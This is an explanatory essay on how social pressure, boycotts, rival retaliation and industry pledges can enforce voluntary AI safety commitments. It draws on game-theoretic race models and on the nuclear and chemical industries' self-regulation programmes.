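# Social pressure, boycotts and coordination among firms as enforcement for voluntary AI commitments

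## How a promise that no court enforces can still constrain a company

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make and that carries no set legal penalty if the company breaks it. It might cover how the company tests its systems, which customers it turns away, or when it would slow down. Many come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Keeping a commitment usually costs money or slows the company down, and a rival that promised nothing, or that quietly breaks its promise, may gain an advantage. With no court or regulator to enforce the commitment, the pressure to keep it has to come from customers, employees, governments and competing firms, which all have something they can withhold from the company.

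In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cite the pledge as one way to keep close competitors from neglecting safety as they race each other. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were not impartial, but their paper is a useful early explanation of why AI companies might need such promises.

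A company that has joined a shared commitment is a signatory, and one that could have joined but did not is an abstainer. A signatory that breaks the commitment is a defector, and critics can hold it to its own words. An abstainer has broken no promise, so critics need some other ground for pressuring it, usually that its rivals accepted a burden and it did not. If the public punishes broken promises severely but ignores companies that never made any, a cautious company lawyer will advise against signing. Defectors and abstainers can both be free riders, companies that benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves.

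### Two developers, once and repeatedly

Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem in which all companies would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by defecting. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard simple model of this problem. Suppose two developers have each promised to test their models thoroughly before release. Each decides whether to keep the promise without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

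| | Firm B keeps its promise | Firm B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B keeps its promise, Firm A earns 5 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If Firm B breaks its promise, Firm A earns 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. Firm A therefore earns more by breaking its promise whatever Firm B does. Firm B faces the same choice, so both break their promises and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping them.

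Trust alone does not give either firm a reason to keep its promise. Let *p* be the probability that Firm A assigns to Firm B keeping its word. Firm A's expected payoff from keeping its own promise is 3*p*. Its expected payoff from breaking it is 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is larger at every value of *p*. Now suppose angry customers reduce the payoff for breaking a promise while the rival keeps its own from 5 to 2. Breaking is then worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so Firm A should keep its promise whenever it thinks Firm B is more likely than not to do the same. Trust now affects the decision because Firm A gains less by exploiting Firm B. Askell and colleagues list five factors that generally favour cooperation: high trust, a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from being the only one to cooperate, a small gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a large loss when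 everybody defects.

Repetition can do the same work without any outside party. Suppose the firms face this choice again and again, and each follows a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger: keep the promise until the other firm breaks it once, then never keep it again. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. It falls when a firm is impatient, and also when the next round may never come. Keeping the promise for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it today brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good when

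δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A firm that values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's therefore has reason to keep its word. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from exploiting a rival falls from 5 to 4, a δ of a third is enough. If that payoff stays at 5 but mutual restraint becomes worth 4 instead of 3, a quarter is enough. Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two firms that expect each other to cheat will both cheat at any value of δ, because cheating is the best response to cheating.

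The formula also makes three assumptions that hold less well for AI: that each firm sees the other's breaches, that the same firms face each other again, and that no single win ends the competition.

The condition also depends on how visible cheating is. If a firm can cheat for *k* rounds before its rival responds, the condition becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ 0.5. A delay of two rounds raises the required δ to about 0.71, and a delay of four raises it to 0.84. Vague wording has a similar effect. Askell and colleagues note that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, so a rival may have nothing definite to respond to. OpenAI's 2018 pledge has this weakness because outsiders would struggle to say when another project had come "close" or whether it counted as "value-aligned".

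The other worry is that the game may not continue. Suppose impatience alone would put δ at 0.9, but each round has a 50% chance of giving one developer a lead nobody can close. The effective δ is then 0.45, which is too low even without counting the prize for winning. Askell and colleagues concede that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a one-shot game. They also give reasons not to assume this will happen. AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and firms that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

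### When two AI firms would slow down unaided

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently wipe out their profits. Instead of racing, the firms can choose pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

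Whether two rival firms race or slow down depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit growth they give up by slowing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed. When both firms slow from racing at top speed to pacing at the speed of safety progress, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its own slower progress reduces its profit growth but its rival's slower progress does it less harm. A firm that slows down alone gives up the larger amount (1 − *g*)α. If the effective rate of disaster is below the first amount, the firms race, and no equilibrium in which firms respond only to current positions has them pacing permanently from a level start at the safety line. If it is above the second, pacing is an equilibrium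 and unconditional racing is not. Between the two, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

In that middle range, a firm cannot bring about restraint simply by slowing down first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a disaster rate of 0.9, a slight leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit. It would earn 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. A grim trigger, here a threat of permanent racing, can solve the problem. If the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms earn at least as much from pacing together as from racing together.

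Secrecy makes this harder, because developers hold models internally before releasing them, and rivals cannot see a breach during that lag. In the same middle range of risk, Fudenberg and Koh find a maximum lag beyond which pacing collapses, because the cheating firm builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and retaliates. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. At very high risk the lag stops mattering, since neither firm wants to race anyway. Low risk is a harder case, because the threat of mutual racing does little to deter a company that privately thinks disaster is unlikely. The model also assumes that both firms share one estimate of the danger, while real companies disagree about it substantially.

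Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to how others behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants were paired and each chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. In the planned comparison, participants' choices did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although the researchers had expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful. Participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

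In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, an opponent's previous Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply in the baseline case. Being behind also seemed to push people towards Unsafe play, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han ran these tests after their planned hypotheses had failed, and individuals playing for modest stakes are only loosely comparable to corporate boards. Still, the finding suggests that answering a breach with another breach can spread unsafe behaviour as well as punish it.

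### Four channels of pressure

Rivals are one of four channels through which a company can pay for breaking its word. The others are customers, staff and governments.

Customers can punish a company by boycotting it, or reward one by "buycotting" it, which means deliberately buying from it. But they may lack the information to do either well. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge for themselves, and add that much of the harm from an unsafe system may fall on people who never bought it. Buyers may therefore not notice when a company breaks a safety promise, and those who do may not be harmed by it.

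Staff can refuse particular work or resign, and job candidates can choose another employer. Staff often know more than customers about what a company is doing. Their leverage depends on how hard they are to replace.

Governments can reward companies that join a commitment, for example with contracts or lighter supervision, and withdraw those benefits from companies that break it. But officials face the same shortage of information as customers. Governments also have their own aims, which may not include the restraint a company has promised.

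Economists would call many of these losses reputational sanctions, meaning that customers, staff, investors or the public think worse of a company and act on it. Rivals can retaliate without thinking worse of the company, by dropping their own restraint. They can also make a conditional commitment from the start, which is a promise that holds only if, or only as long as, others do the same.

Penalties from customers, staff and officials add up, but their total can still be too small to deter a company from breaking a promise. Suppose a company would gain 10, in any unit of money, by breaking a safety promise. If outsiders detect the breach, it loses 4 in departing customers, 3 in departing staff and 2 in official goodwill. These losses total 9, so the company still gains 1 by breaking the promise, even if it is certain to be caught.

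If rivals also retaliate, the company loses another 5 and the total penalty rises to 14. If *q* is the probability of detection, the expected penalty is 14*q*, and the company complies once this exceeds 10, which happens when *q* is above about 0.71. Retaliation makes the difference only because the other penalties are already in place, since a loss of 5 alone would not deter a company from a gain of 10. Without the staff penalty, the required probability rises to 0.91. Without the customer penalty instead, the total is exactly 10, and the company is indifferent even if detection is certain. When one channel fails, such as a boycott that makes a company lose less than it gains, an observer cannot conclude that the channel is worthless, because one more penalty might have been enough to make the company comply.

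### What it costs to stay outside

The calculation so far applies to a company that has already made a promise. Whether a company makes one at all depends on what it would lose by staying out of a commitment that its rivals have joined.

In a hypothetical industry of ten similar firms, joining a voluntary commitment costs each firm 3 units in testing, delay and lost business. A firm that stays out loses 0.5 units for every rival that has joined, because customers, recruits and officials notice that it hasn't. A firm should therefore join once more than six rivals have, because it would then lose more than 3 units by staying out.

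The same firms, facing the same costs, can settle into either of two stable outcomes. If nobody has joined, a firm loses nothing by staying out and the first to sign would pay 3 for no return, so nobody signs. If everybody has joined, a firm that left would save 3 but lose 4.5, so nobody leaves. Which outcome holds depends on history, or on a push large enough to bring in eight firms together, since each then has seven rivals inside and wants to stay. A conditional commitment that binds nobody until eight firms have signed can supply that push, because no firm risks being bound alone.

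This optimistic case for voluntary promises resembles the strategy that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a "race to the top", which means setting an example on safety and using market pressure to make rivals copy it. However, the numerical example leaves out the business that an abstainer may pick up when restrained rivals turn it away. If the abstainer gains 0.2 in sales for each restrained rival, its net loss per rival is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

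| Rivals that have joined | Abstainer's loss from pressure | Abstainer's gain in sales | Net cost of abstaining | Cost of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3 |

Even with all nine rivals inside, abstaining costs 2.7 and joining costs 3. Joining is therefore always the more expensive choice, and an industry in which every firm joins is no longer stable. A small sales gain, anything above about 0.17 per rival, is enough to cause this. At 0.1, universal membership would remain stable, but a firm would wait for eight rivals to join instead of seven. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to the pressure on the next firm unless one also knows how much business the signatories are giving up. Firms that promise to publish a report give up almost none, while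 firms that promise to refuse a class of customers lose them to any competitor willing to serve them.

### Who pays for the punishing

Someone has to punish a company that breaks its promise, and whoever does so gives something up. A customer who boycotts gives up a product they preferred, an engineer who resigns gives up a salary, and an agency that turns away the best supplier makes do with a worse one. If the company then behaves better, everyone benefits, including those who did nothing. Each of them therefore has a reason to leave the punishment to others. Someone who does this while still wanting the company punished is called a second-order free rider.

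Rivals partly escape the problem when there are only two of them. In the table of payoffs above, a firm whose rival has broken its promise earns 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it, so it gains by retaliating and has no other firm to leave the job to. The problem is worse with ten firms, because a firm retaliates by abandoning its own restraint. Unlike a boycott, which can single out the defector, this also punishes the eight other loyal signatories and may look to them like a new breach.

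In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled the difficulty of enforcing a norm through punishment by peers. In his model, as described in Galan and Izquierdo's *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005), twenty simulated agents get repeated chances to defect. A defector gains 3 and every other agent loses 1. Agents who see the defection may punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. Strategies that earn more spread through the population, with occasional random changes. Agents who don't punish tend to do better than those who do, so punishment dies out and defection takes over. Axelrod ran five simulations of 100 generations each and judged that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo re-ran the model in 1,000 simulations of up to a million generations and confirmed his conclusion.

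Axelrod's proposed remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. Cooperation took hold in all five of his runs with metanorms. In longer simulations, Galan and Izquierdo also found cooperation almost always established after 100 generations, but it usually disappeared in the long run. When cooperation succeeds, defections become rare and hard to spot, so agents who neglect to punish are seldom caught. The habit of punishing then decays, and the next bold defector meets no resistance. The remedy also relied on very large penalties. An agent could gain 3 from defecting in a round and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the losses from metanorm punishment, for both the punisher and the punished, to a tenth, which they thought more realistic, cooperation collapsed quickly.

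*The evolution of metanorms* reports a more encouraging replication, with results that generally support Axelrod. It also rejects his suggestion that the readiness to punish defectors and the readiness to punish bystanders must go together, whereas Galan and Izquierdo doubt that cooperation could last without that link. The disagreement matters for boycotts because the link is often missing in practice. Far more people will criticise a company for breaking its word than will criticise a friend for continuing to use its products.

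In laboratory games, some people punish others at their own expense with no prospect of repayment, though critics doubt that the behaviour carries over to ordinary life. That doubt matters less when people can punish a company without giving up much. A subscriber who moves to an equally good rival service loses a few minutes, and an engineer with another offer in hand may lose nothing by resigning. A government department that has built its systems around one supplier would lose much more by switching.

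## A mathematical model of an AI race with voluntary pledges

Keeping a safety promise slows a developer down, which matters most when the first to finish takes nearly everything. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such a race, in which developers may sign a safety pledge and only signatories who break it are punished. In the model, these pledges produce safe development where the danger justifies the delay, and leave developers free to take risks where it does not. But the model assumes that violators are always punished, and whether this would happen with real pledges is an open question.

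### The race without a pledge

The paper extends a baseline model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers race to dominate a field of AI, and each works either safely or unsafely in every round. Safe work costs *c* and moves a developer one step forward, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it *s* steps. Each round, the two share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, which the two split if they finish together. A developer that always works unsafely faces a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

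The table gives the average payoff per round to the developer named on the left.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Works unsafely** | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) |

In the main examples, *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 10,000 × 1.5/100 = 150 per round. The unsafe developer also takes 2.4 of the 4 units of market benefit each round, for a total of 152.4. If the risk of disaster is 0.6, it has a 40% chance of escaping disaster, which reduces its expected payoff to 0.4 × 152.4 = 60.96 per round. The other cells are calculated in the same way.

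| Developer's payoff | Risk 0.2 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against safe | 121.92 | 60.96 | 15.24 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

At a risk of 0.6, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma in which both work unsafely and earn 30.8 each, though they would earn 51 each if both worked safely. At a risk of 0.2, they earn more if both work unsafely. The two payoffs are equal when 77(1 − *p*) = 51, at a risk of about 0.34.

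Customers can do little about this in a short race. In the 2019 model, they may find out that a developer is working unsafely and refuse its product for that round. Even if they always find out, an unsafe developer facing a safe one still earns 0.4 × 150 = 60, which is more than 51, because the boycott takes away the round's sales but not the prize. In a race of a million rounds, the prize averages only 0.01 a round, so nearly all earnings come from sales and the same boycott would be decisive. Han and colleagues find that monitoring matters greatly in long races, while speed determines the outcome of short ones.

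Retaliation doesn't help much in a short race either. The 2019 model includes developers who begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. A rival that starts unsafely gains a lead of half a step. The copier then moves at the same speed as the rival, so it never catches up and loses the whole prize.

### How strategies spread

Han and colleagues do not assume that developers work out their best move. They assume that developers imitate success, in a population of 100:

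1. Each developer's score is its average payoff against the rest of the population.
2. A random developer compares its score with that of another.
3. It copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the other's lead in score and β sets how strongly scores matter. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss.
4. Very rarely, a developer tries a different strategy at random. That strategy either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next experiment.
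5. The chances of each strategy replacing each other one determine how much time the population spends with each in the long run. This share of time is the strategy's frequency.

At a risk of 0.6, a single developer that switches to unsafe work in a population of safe developers scores 60.96, while the others average 50.49. With β = 1, the value used for the main results, a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one copies it with a probability above 0.9999. A lone safe developer among unsafe ones scores 0.6, while the others score about 31, and they almost never copy it. The long-run frequency of safe work is therefore close to zero.

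A shortcut gives the same answer for any two strategies in a large population. If we add each strategy's payoff against itself to its payoff against the other, the strategy with the larger sum usually prevails. At a risk of 0.6, safe work totals 51.6 and unsafe work 91.76. Safe work has the larger sum only when the risk is above about 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between 0.34 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, where developers would be better off if all worked safely but imitation leads them all to work unsafely. The zone widens with more than two racers, since a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

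### Punishing every risk-taker

An obvious remedy is to punish developers who work unsafely. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add developers to the model who always work safely and slow down any rival that worked unsafely in the previous round. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher. They suggest that punishment in practice could mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate.

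Suppose punishment cuts the unsafe developer's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the punisher's by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7. After the first round, the unsafe developer needs another 98.5 steps, which take 197 rounds. The punisher needs another 99 steps, which take about 141 rounds, so it wins the whole prize. Its payoff averages about 71.5 a round, while the unsafe developer's averages 1.7.

At a risk of 0.6, punishment steers the population towards safe work, as intended. It does the same at a risk of 0.2, although developers would then earn more by taking the risk. At this lower risk, punishers' payoffs total 51 + 71.5 = 122.5 and unsafe developers' total 61.6 + 1.7 = 63.3, so the population settles on safe work. Each developer then earns 51 instead of the 61.6 that unsafe work would have brought, a loss of about 17%. The paper calls this over-regulation. To avoid it, an enforcer would need to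 know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, and often nobody does until a technology is already in wide use.

Han and colleagues also model rewards, in which safe developers speed up other safe developers, and find that these do not suppress low-risk innovation. Within the dilemma zone, however, punishment usually suppresses unsafe work at least as well as rewards do. Developers who reward others also do worse than safe developers who accept rewards but give none.

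The model's case against over-regulation measures the public interest only by the developers' own payoffs. A developer loses only its winnings in a disaster, so a one-in-five chance of disaster looks worth taking. At that risk, unsafe work brings each developer an extra 10.6 a round. If a disaster also did more than 53 a round in harm to outsiders, roughly what one safe developer earns, the expected harm would outweigh the gain. For systems that could seriously hurt people outside the race, fewer levels of risk are worth taking than the model implies, and possibly none are.

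### Adding the pledge

In the 2021 model, two developers can pledge before the race to work safely in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, which makes it a conditional commitment. Signing is voluntary and may carry a small cost. Only a developer that breaks a pledge in force can face sanctions. The model has five strategies.

| Strategy | Signs? | If both sign | If no pledge is in force | Faces sanctions? |
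|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing signatory | Yes | Works safely and punishes a defector | Works unsafely | No |
| Non-enforcing signatory | Yes | Works safely and never punishes | Works unsafely | No |
| Defector | Yes | Works unsafely | Works unsafely | Yes |
| Risk-taking abstainer | No | – | Works unsafely | No |
| Safe abstainer | No | – | Works safely | No |

The pledge solves the copier's problem because each developer learns whom it faces before the race begins. A signatory that meets an abstainer works unsafely from the first round, so the abstainer gets no head start. At a risk (*p*) of 0.6, the signatory and the abstainer each earn 30.8, while two loyal signatories earn 51 each. If signing is free, enforcing signatories outperform risk-taking abstainers whenever 51 exceeds 77(1 − *p*), which is exactly when developers as a group prefer safe work. At a risk of 0.2, abstainers earn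 61.6, signatories are worse off, and risk-taking spreads unpunished.

Signing a pledge does not by itself stop a firm from defecting. A firm that signs and then works unsafely earns 60.96 against a signatory that never punishes, which is more than it would earn by keeping the pledge. Against a signatory that does punish, it earns 1.7 with the speeds used above.

When signing is free and the risk is 0.6, enforcing signatories have a frequency of about 98% under the imitation process, and developers work safely about 99% of the time. The other 1% comes from second-order free riding, in which enforcement decays while nobody is defecting, and defectors then take over until enforcers return. Galan and Izquierdo's longer simulations show the same pattern.

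Han and colleagues report that developers who take risks and don't sign the pledge dominate when risk is low, while signatories who enforce the pledge dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, developers who work safely without signing dominate. Universal punishment can also produce safety at a risk of 0.6 if it is effective and burdens the punisher little. In that case, the pledge still has the advantage of leaving developers free to take risks when the danger is low.

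When punishment greatly slows the enforcer, the pledge helps in the dilemma zone too. Suppose that slowing a defector by 1 also slows the enforcer by 1, which stops its own work altogether. At a risk of 0.6, the defector then earns about 21.8 and the enforcer loses about 1. Universal punishment then leaves unsafe work common in much of the dilemma zone. Pledges reduce it, but some defectors survive. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports a similar advantage in ordinary cooperation games, where prior agreements produce more cooperation than punishment alone as long as arranging them doesn't reduce the players' payoffs too much.

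The 2021 paper also replaces peer enforcers with an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations. The institution slows defectors without developers having to give anything up, so the enforcing signatory drops out and four strategies remain. The results are similar to those with peer enforcers. Sanctions against all unsafe work suppress risk-taking when the risk is low, while sanctions against pledge-breakers alone allow it and still reduce unsafe work in the dilemma zone. Cutting the offender's speed by 0.5 instead of 1 caused less over-regulation when the sanction applied to all unsafe work, but reduced unsafe work less in the dilemma zone.

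### The enforcement the model takes for granted

Han and colleagues state openly that the pledges in their model are binding and that developers know breaking one brings sanctions. They call this a voluntary "hard law" mechanism. They argue that legal contracts could enforce the pledges, through an institution that would probably have to be international. A company's voluntary commitment has no such contract. The model therefore shows what pledges could achieve with reliable enforcement, but it gives no evidence that reputation or rivalry would provide that enforcement.

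Enforcers in the model see a breach after one round. If the defector at a risk of 0.6 could hide its breach for 37 rounds, just over half the time it needs to finish, the punishment would come too late to erase its lead, and the defector would finish one round before the enforcer.

The penalty also has to be severe. At the speeds used above, a rival's penalty cuts a defector's pace by two thirds. Press coverage or a refusal to collaborate seems unlikely to slow a large AI company that much, since it has its own staff, data and computers. If the penalty only reduced the defector's speed from 1.5 to 1.2, the defector would still finish well before its safe rival, and imitation would still favour breaking the pledge.

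Enforcement looks easier in the model than it would be in an industry with several competitors. The enforcer earns 71.5 when it punishes a defector and 51 when its partner is loyal, because it wins the whole prize by slowing the defector down. Customers and employees who punish a company don't win that prize. Even a rival would hesitate to punish a defector if a third developer were in the race, because an enforcer that slowed itself to a speed of 0.7 would lose to a third developer moving safely at a speed of 1.

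The pledge is also between two developers, and Han and colleagues leave pledges among larger groups to future work. Signatories work safely with each other but unsafely against abstainers. A company that trains one main model for every market cannot easily do both, which brings back the problem that retaliation also hits loyal signatories.

### Networks, regulators, users and the media

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) drop the earlier assumption that every developer competes with and learns from every other. Placing developers on a grid, with four or eight neighbours each, hardly changes the results. In networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe work falls across almost all combinations of risk and speed, and it falls further when connected developers tend to share neighbours.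 They suggest that influencing a small, well-connected minority could move everyone else. Their simulations use populations of 100 or more and include no pledges, so the finding applies only loosely to pledges among a handful of frontier developers.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, ask who would pay for good monitoring. In their model, a government requires AI companies to hire private regulators, which choose whether to invest in detecting unsafe work. Paying regulators a bounty for each offender they catch fails because companies behave when they see a capable regulator. The regulator then earns no bounties and has little reason to stay capable. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay regulators by default and withhold the money if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. The government must be able to spot those misses,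 so it still needs monitoring skills. Payments that are too generous bring back over-regulation.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development with reputation as the only sanction. Users decide whether to adopt a product, and some pay for reliable reporting on whether its creator works safely. In one standard setting, the reporting is right 90% of the time, a creator earns 0.4 from each adoption, and safety costs it 0.1. If the remaining users adopt everything, working safely is more profitable only when at least about 31% of users follow the reliable reports. Doubling the cost of safety doubles the required share.

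The result tends to be a cycle. Reliable reporting makes unsafe products unprofitable, users then stop paying for reports they no longer seem to need, and unsafe creators return to exploit them. Of 1,172,286 starting mixes of strategies, 38.6% led to a state where every creator worked unsafely and every user refused to adopt. In smaller simulated populations, occasional random changes of strategy allowed an escape from that state. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also find that cooperation breaks down if safety or reliable reporting costs too much. Because this model has no final prize, customers control a creator's whole income, which makes it a far more favourable setting for boycotts than the short race. It also covers only harm to users, who have their own reasons to avoid a dangerous product.

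Other models also depend on attentive users. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users who trust AI only when regulators do their job well can bring about effective regulation and safe development, provided regulation is not too expensive. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as a decision to monitor less over repeated interactions. Unless monitoring is easy, the incentives in that model let AI companies shift more and more risk onto their users.

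Some researchers have also used language models as the players. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), AI agents play users, developers and regulators, and in one version users can see a regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust a product. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can pay to investigate developers. Such experiments can test whether a result holds when players reason in words instead of copying the strategy that scores highest. They are weak evidence about companies, since a language model playing a developer has no shareholders and no real prize to lose.

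## What chemicals and nuclear power show about industry self-policing

Nuclear power and chemicals offer some of the best evidence on whether companies' voluntary safety promises work. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. US electricity companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their nuclear plants. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The US chemical industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which at first relied on its members to assess themselves.

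### Why one firm's accident hurts its rivals

When outsiders cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, an accident at either damages the reputation of both. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) compares this shared reputation to a common pasture, which every firm uses and any firm can ruin. Governments and insurers can spread the harm further. US officials could not establish which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so they charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. After the Bhopal disaster, some insurers became reluctant to cover any business connected with chemicals.

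Barnett and King measured the damage through share prices. They looked at 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and tracked other chemical firms' shares over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, not far below the 1.4% that the company responsible lost in an average accident over the whole period. Once Responsible Care began, the loss to other firms was negligible.

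A firm that loses almost as much from a rival's accident as from its own has good reason to care how the rival behaves. INPO's founding chairman said of the nuclear companies that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill agreed, concluding in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

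A shared reputation also gives firms a reason to reassure the public without changing much else. Responsible Care's members gave thousands of plant tours, and their trade association spent millions of dollars on advertising. Barnett and King found that accidents at member companies hurt other firms' share prices less once the programme existed. They suggest that openness was the reason, since people who already understood a plant's risks would be less alarmed by an accident. Members were no better protected than non-members against accidents elsewhere, so non-members benefited without joining. Some other change around 1990 could explain the smaller losses, although they found no evidence that fading memories of Bhopal did. Share prices also cannot show whether the plants became safer or cleaner.

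### Promises with no outside check

Responsible Care reached the United States in 1989, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership. The industry needed better publicity. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%, and only people living within a few miles of a plant told one company from another.

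Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but gave no amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

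Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association required no outside verification. Its stated policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for this. Its board consisted of chemical executives, one of whom described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

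Economists would expect two problems with a self-policing programme. Poor performers may join to disguise their record (adverse selection), and members may do less than they promised because nobody can observe their effort (moral hazard). Since good and bad firms can both claim membership, campaigners and customers find it harder to identify the worst firms, and the programme may weaken the pressure that led to its creation.

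### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which US manufacturing plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business. A facility's score was the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, so a large plant making a dirty product did not automatically count as a poor performer.

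Larger firms, firms with well-known names and firms with worse scores were more likely to join. Although the programme was meant to reduce pollution, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members from 1990. The difference was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8.

Over the whole period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%, so a member could truthfully report great progress while doing no better than firms that had made no commitment. The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, still publishes such figures, including a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants on its page *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*. Readers can't judge the programme's effect from that figure without knowing how non-members' emissions changed over the same years.

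King and Lenox made the same comparison for total emissions. They estimated, at the firm level, that the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, and by less than 2 points among members. One explanation they offer is that the programme drew public attention to the firms outside it. If so, those firms did face pressure for staying out, and they responded by cutting emissions faster.

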